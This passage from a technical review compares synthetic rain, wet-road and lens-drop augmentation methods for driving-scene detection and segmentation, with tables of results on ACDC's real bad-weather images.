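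A-BDD suggests the opposite, since streaks were its most useful effect and puddles gave no benefit. However, its differences were about a point, and its reflections come from a different program. Nobody has tested this directly by training a network on CascadeRS's reflections alone.

Other evidence suggests that wet road surfaces matter more than falling rain, at least for segmentation. The large gains from CascadeRS were on road and sidewalk, the surfaces that water changes most. Training on Cityscapes-Rain, which has streaks and fog but no wet ground, lowered SegFormer's score. *WeatherDG* (2024) trains networks on bad-weather images from a diffusion model. It shows a rainy scene in which MIC, the self-training method, mistakes reflections on the road for vehicles. Training on the generated images reduced this error.

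Hammam and colleagues doubted whether generative models can control the size of raindrops or the reflectivity of a wet street. If wet roads matter most, the doubt about reflectivity looks more important.

The size of a raindrop on the glass determines whether it hides a car. CascadeRS does not draw these drops, although they often appear in the ACDC photographs. In A-BDD, the two wet-street sets with lens drops scored 50.7 and 51.6, one below and one above the sets without drops, so the scores don't show whether adding drops helps. CascadeRS is also designed for daylight, and the researchers say that its reflectivity settings would need adjusting for night, when wet roads reflect headlamps and street lights.

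### Drawn, rendered and generated rain in one test

*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) compares several sources of bad-weather images on the same real photographs. In its main method, the CARLA simulator replays a drive in clear weather and again in rain, fog or darkness, which gives matching pairs of images. A diffusion model can make the pairs look more realistic. A GAN learns from the pairs how weather changes a picture, then applies the change to real clear-weather photographs from ACDC.

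The alternative was a program that followed simple drawing rules. For rain, it removed 60% of the colour, shifted the picture towards blue and darkened it. It then drew up to three groups of 100 to 500 short slanted lines, added blurred drops on the windscreen and blurred the result.

Every detector in the comparison also trained on the clear ACDC photographs. The table gives average precision over ACDC's clear and bad-weather validation images.

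| Added training images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| CARLA renders | 29.9 |
| CARLA renders and diffusion images | 20.6 or 29.5, depending on the diffusion model |
| Photographs edited by drawing rules | 32.5 |
| Photographs edited by the GAN | 33.0 |
| Real bad-weather photographs | 36.4 |

Both kinds of edited photograph beat the rendered and diffusion images, as Hammam and colleagues would have expected. But the edited photographs had an advantage because they showed streets from the same dataset as the test images. The GAN trained on plain CARLA pairs did slightly better than versions trained on diffusion images.

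The GAN's edits gave weaker results on rain alone. A detector trained with its rainy photographs scored 31.9 on real rain, no better than the 32.1 of one trained with its foggy photographs. Training with real photographs of rain gave 35.9. Some of that advantage comes from new scenes rather than from the rain, since training with real photographs of snow gave 34.2.

For segmentation, Shapiro and colleagues used Rein, the method that adds small corrections to a large frozen backbone, and repeated each experiment ten times.

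| Added training images | mIoU in real rain |
|---|---|
| None, only clear photographs | 78.7 |
| Photographs edited by drawing rules | 79.5 |
| Drawn edits, GAN edits and simulator-based diffusion images | 79.0 |
| Real bad-weather photographs | 82.4 |

The drawing rules gained 0.9 points before rounding, about a quarter of the gain from real photographs, and the more elaborate mix gained 0.3. The mix scored higher over all conditions combined, but mostly because it improved segmentation in clear weather. The rain results also rest on few images. According to *A Framework for Low-Effort Training Data Generation for Urban Semantic Segmentation* (2025), ACDC has 406 bad-weather validation images, split equally between four conditions, so only about 100 show rain.

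Other methods sometimes work better than simple drawing. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) cites a comparison on BDD100K in which style transfer, which gives a photograph the look of another picture, led to better detection in real bad weather than either drawn or GAN-made effects. The best method can also depend on the weather. In *Style Transfer with Diffusion Models for Synthetic-to-Real Domain Adaptation* (2025), a new diffusion method, CACTI, gave the best segmentation in fog and at night, while an earlier one, DATUM, was slightly better in rain and snow.

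General image editors can also make an image's labels wrong. When Tijink and colleagues used Google's Nano Banana to add rain to Cityscapes photographs, the rain looked realistic, but the model sometimes removed moving objects from the street, leaving labels for objects that were no longer there.

The starting network limits how much any of these methods can add. Rein scored 78.7 in real rain after training only on clear photographs, whereas the SegFormer network in the CascadeRS experiments scored 42.6. Part of that difference comes from Rein's training on clear photographs of ACDC's own streets. Adding real bad-weather photographs to its training still raised Rein's score in rain by 3.7 points. At ACDC's average of 3.3 hours per image, labelling its 1,600 bad-weather training photographs would take about 5,300 hours, while the drawing rules reuse existing labels.
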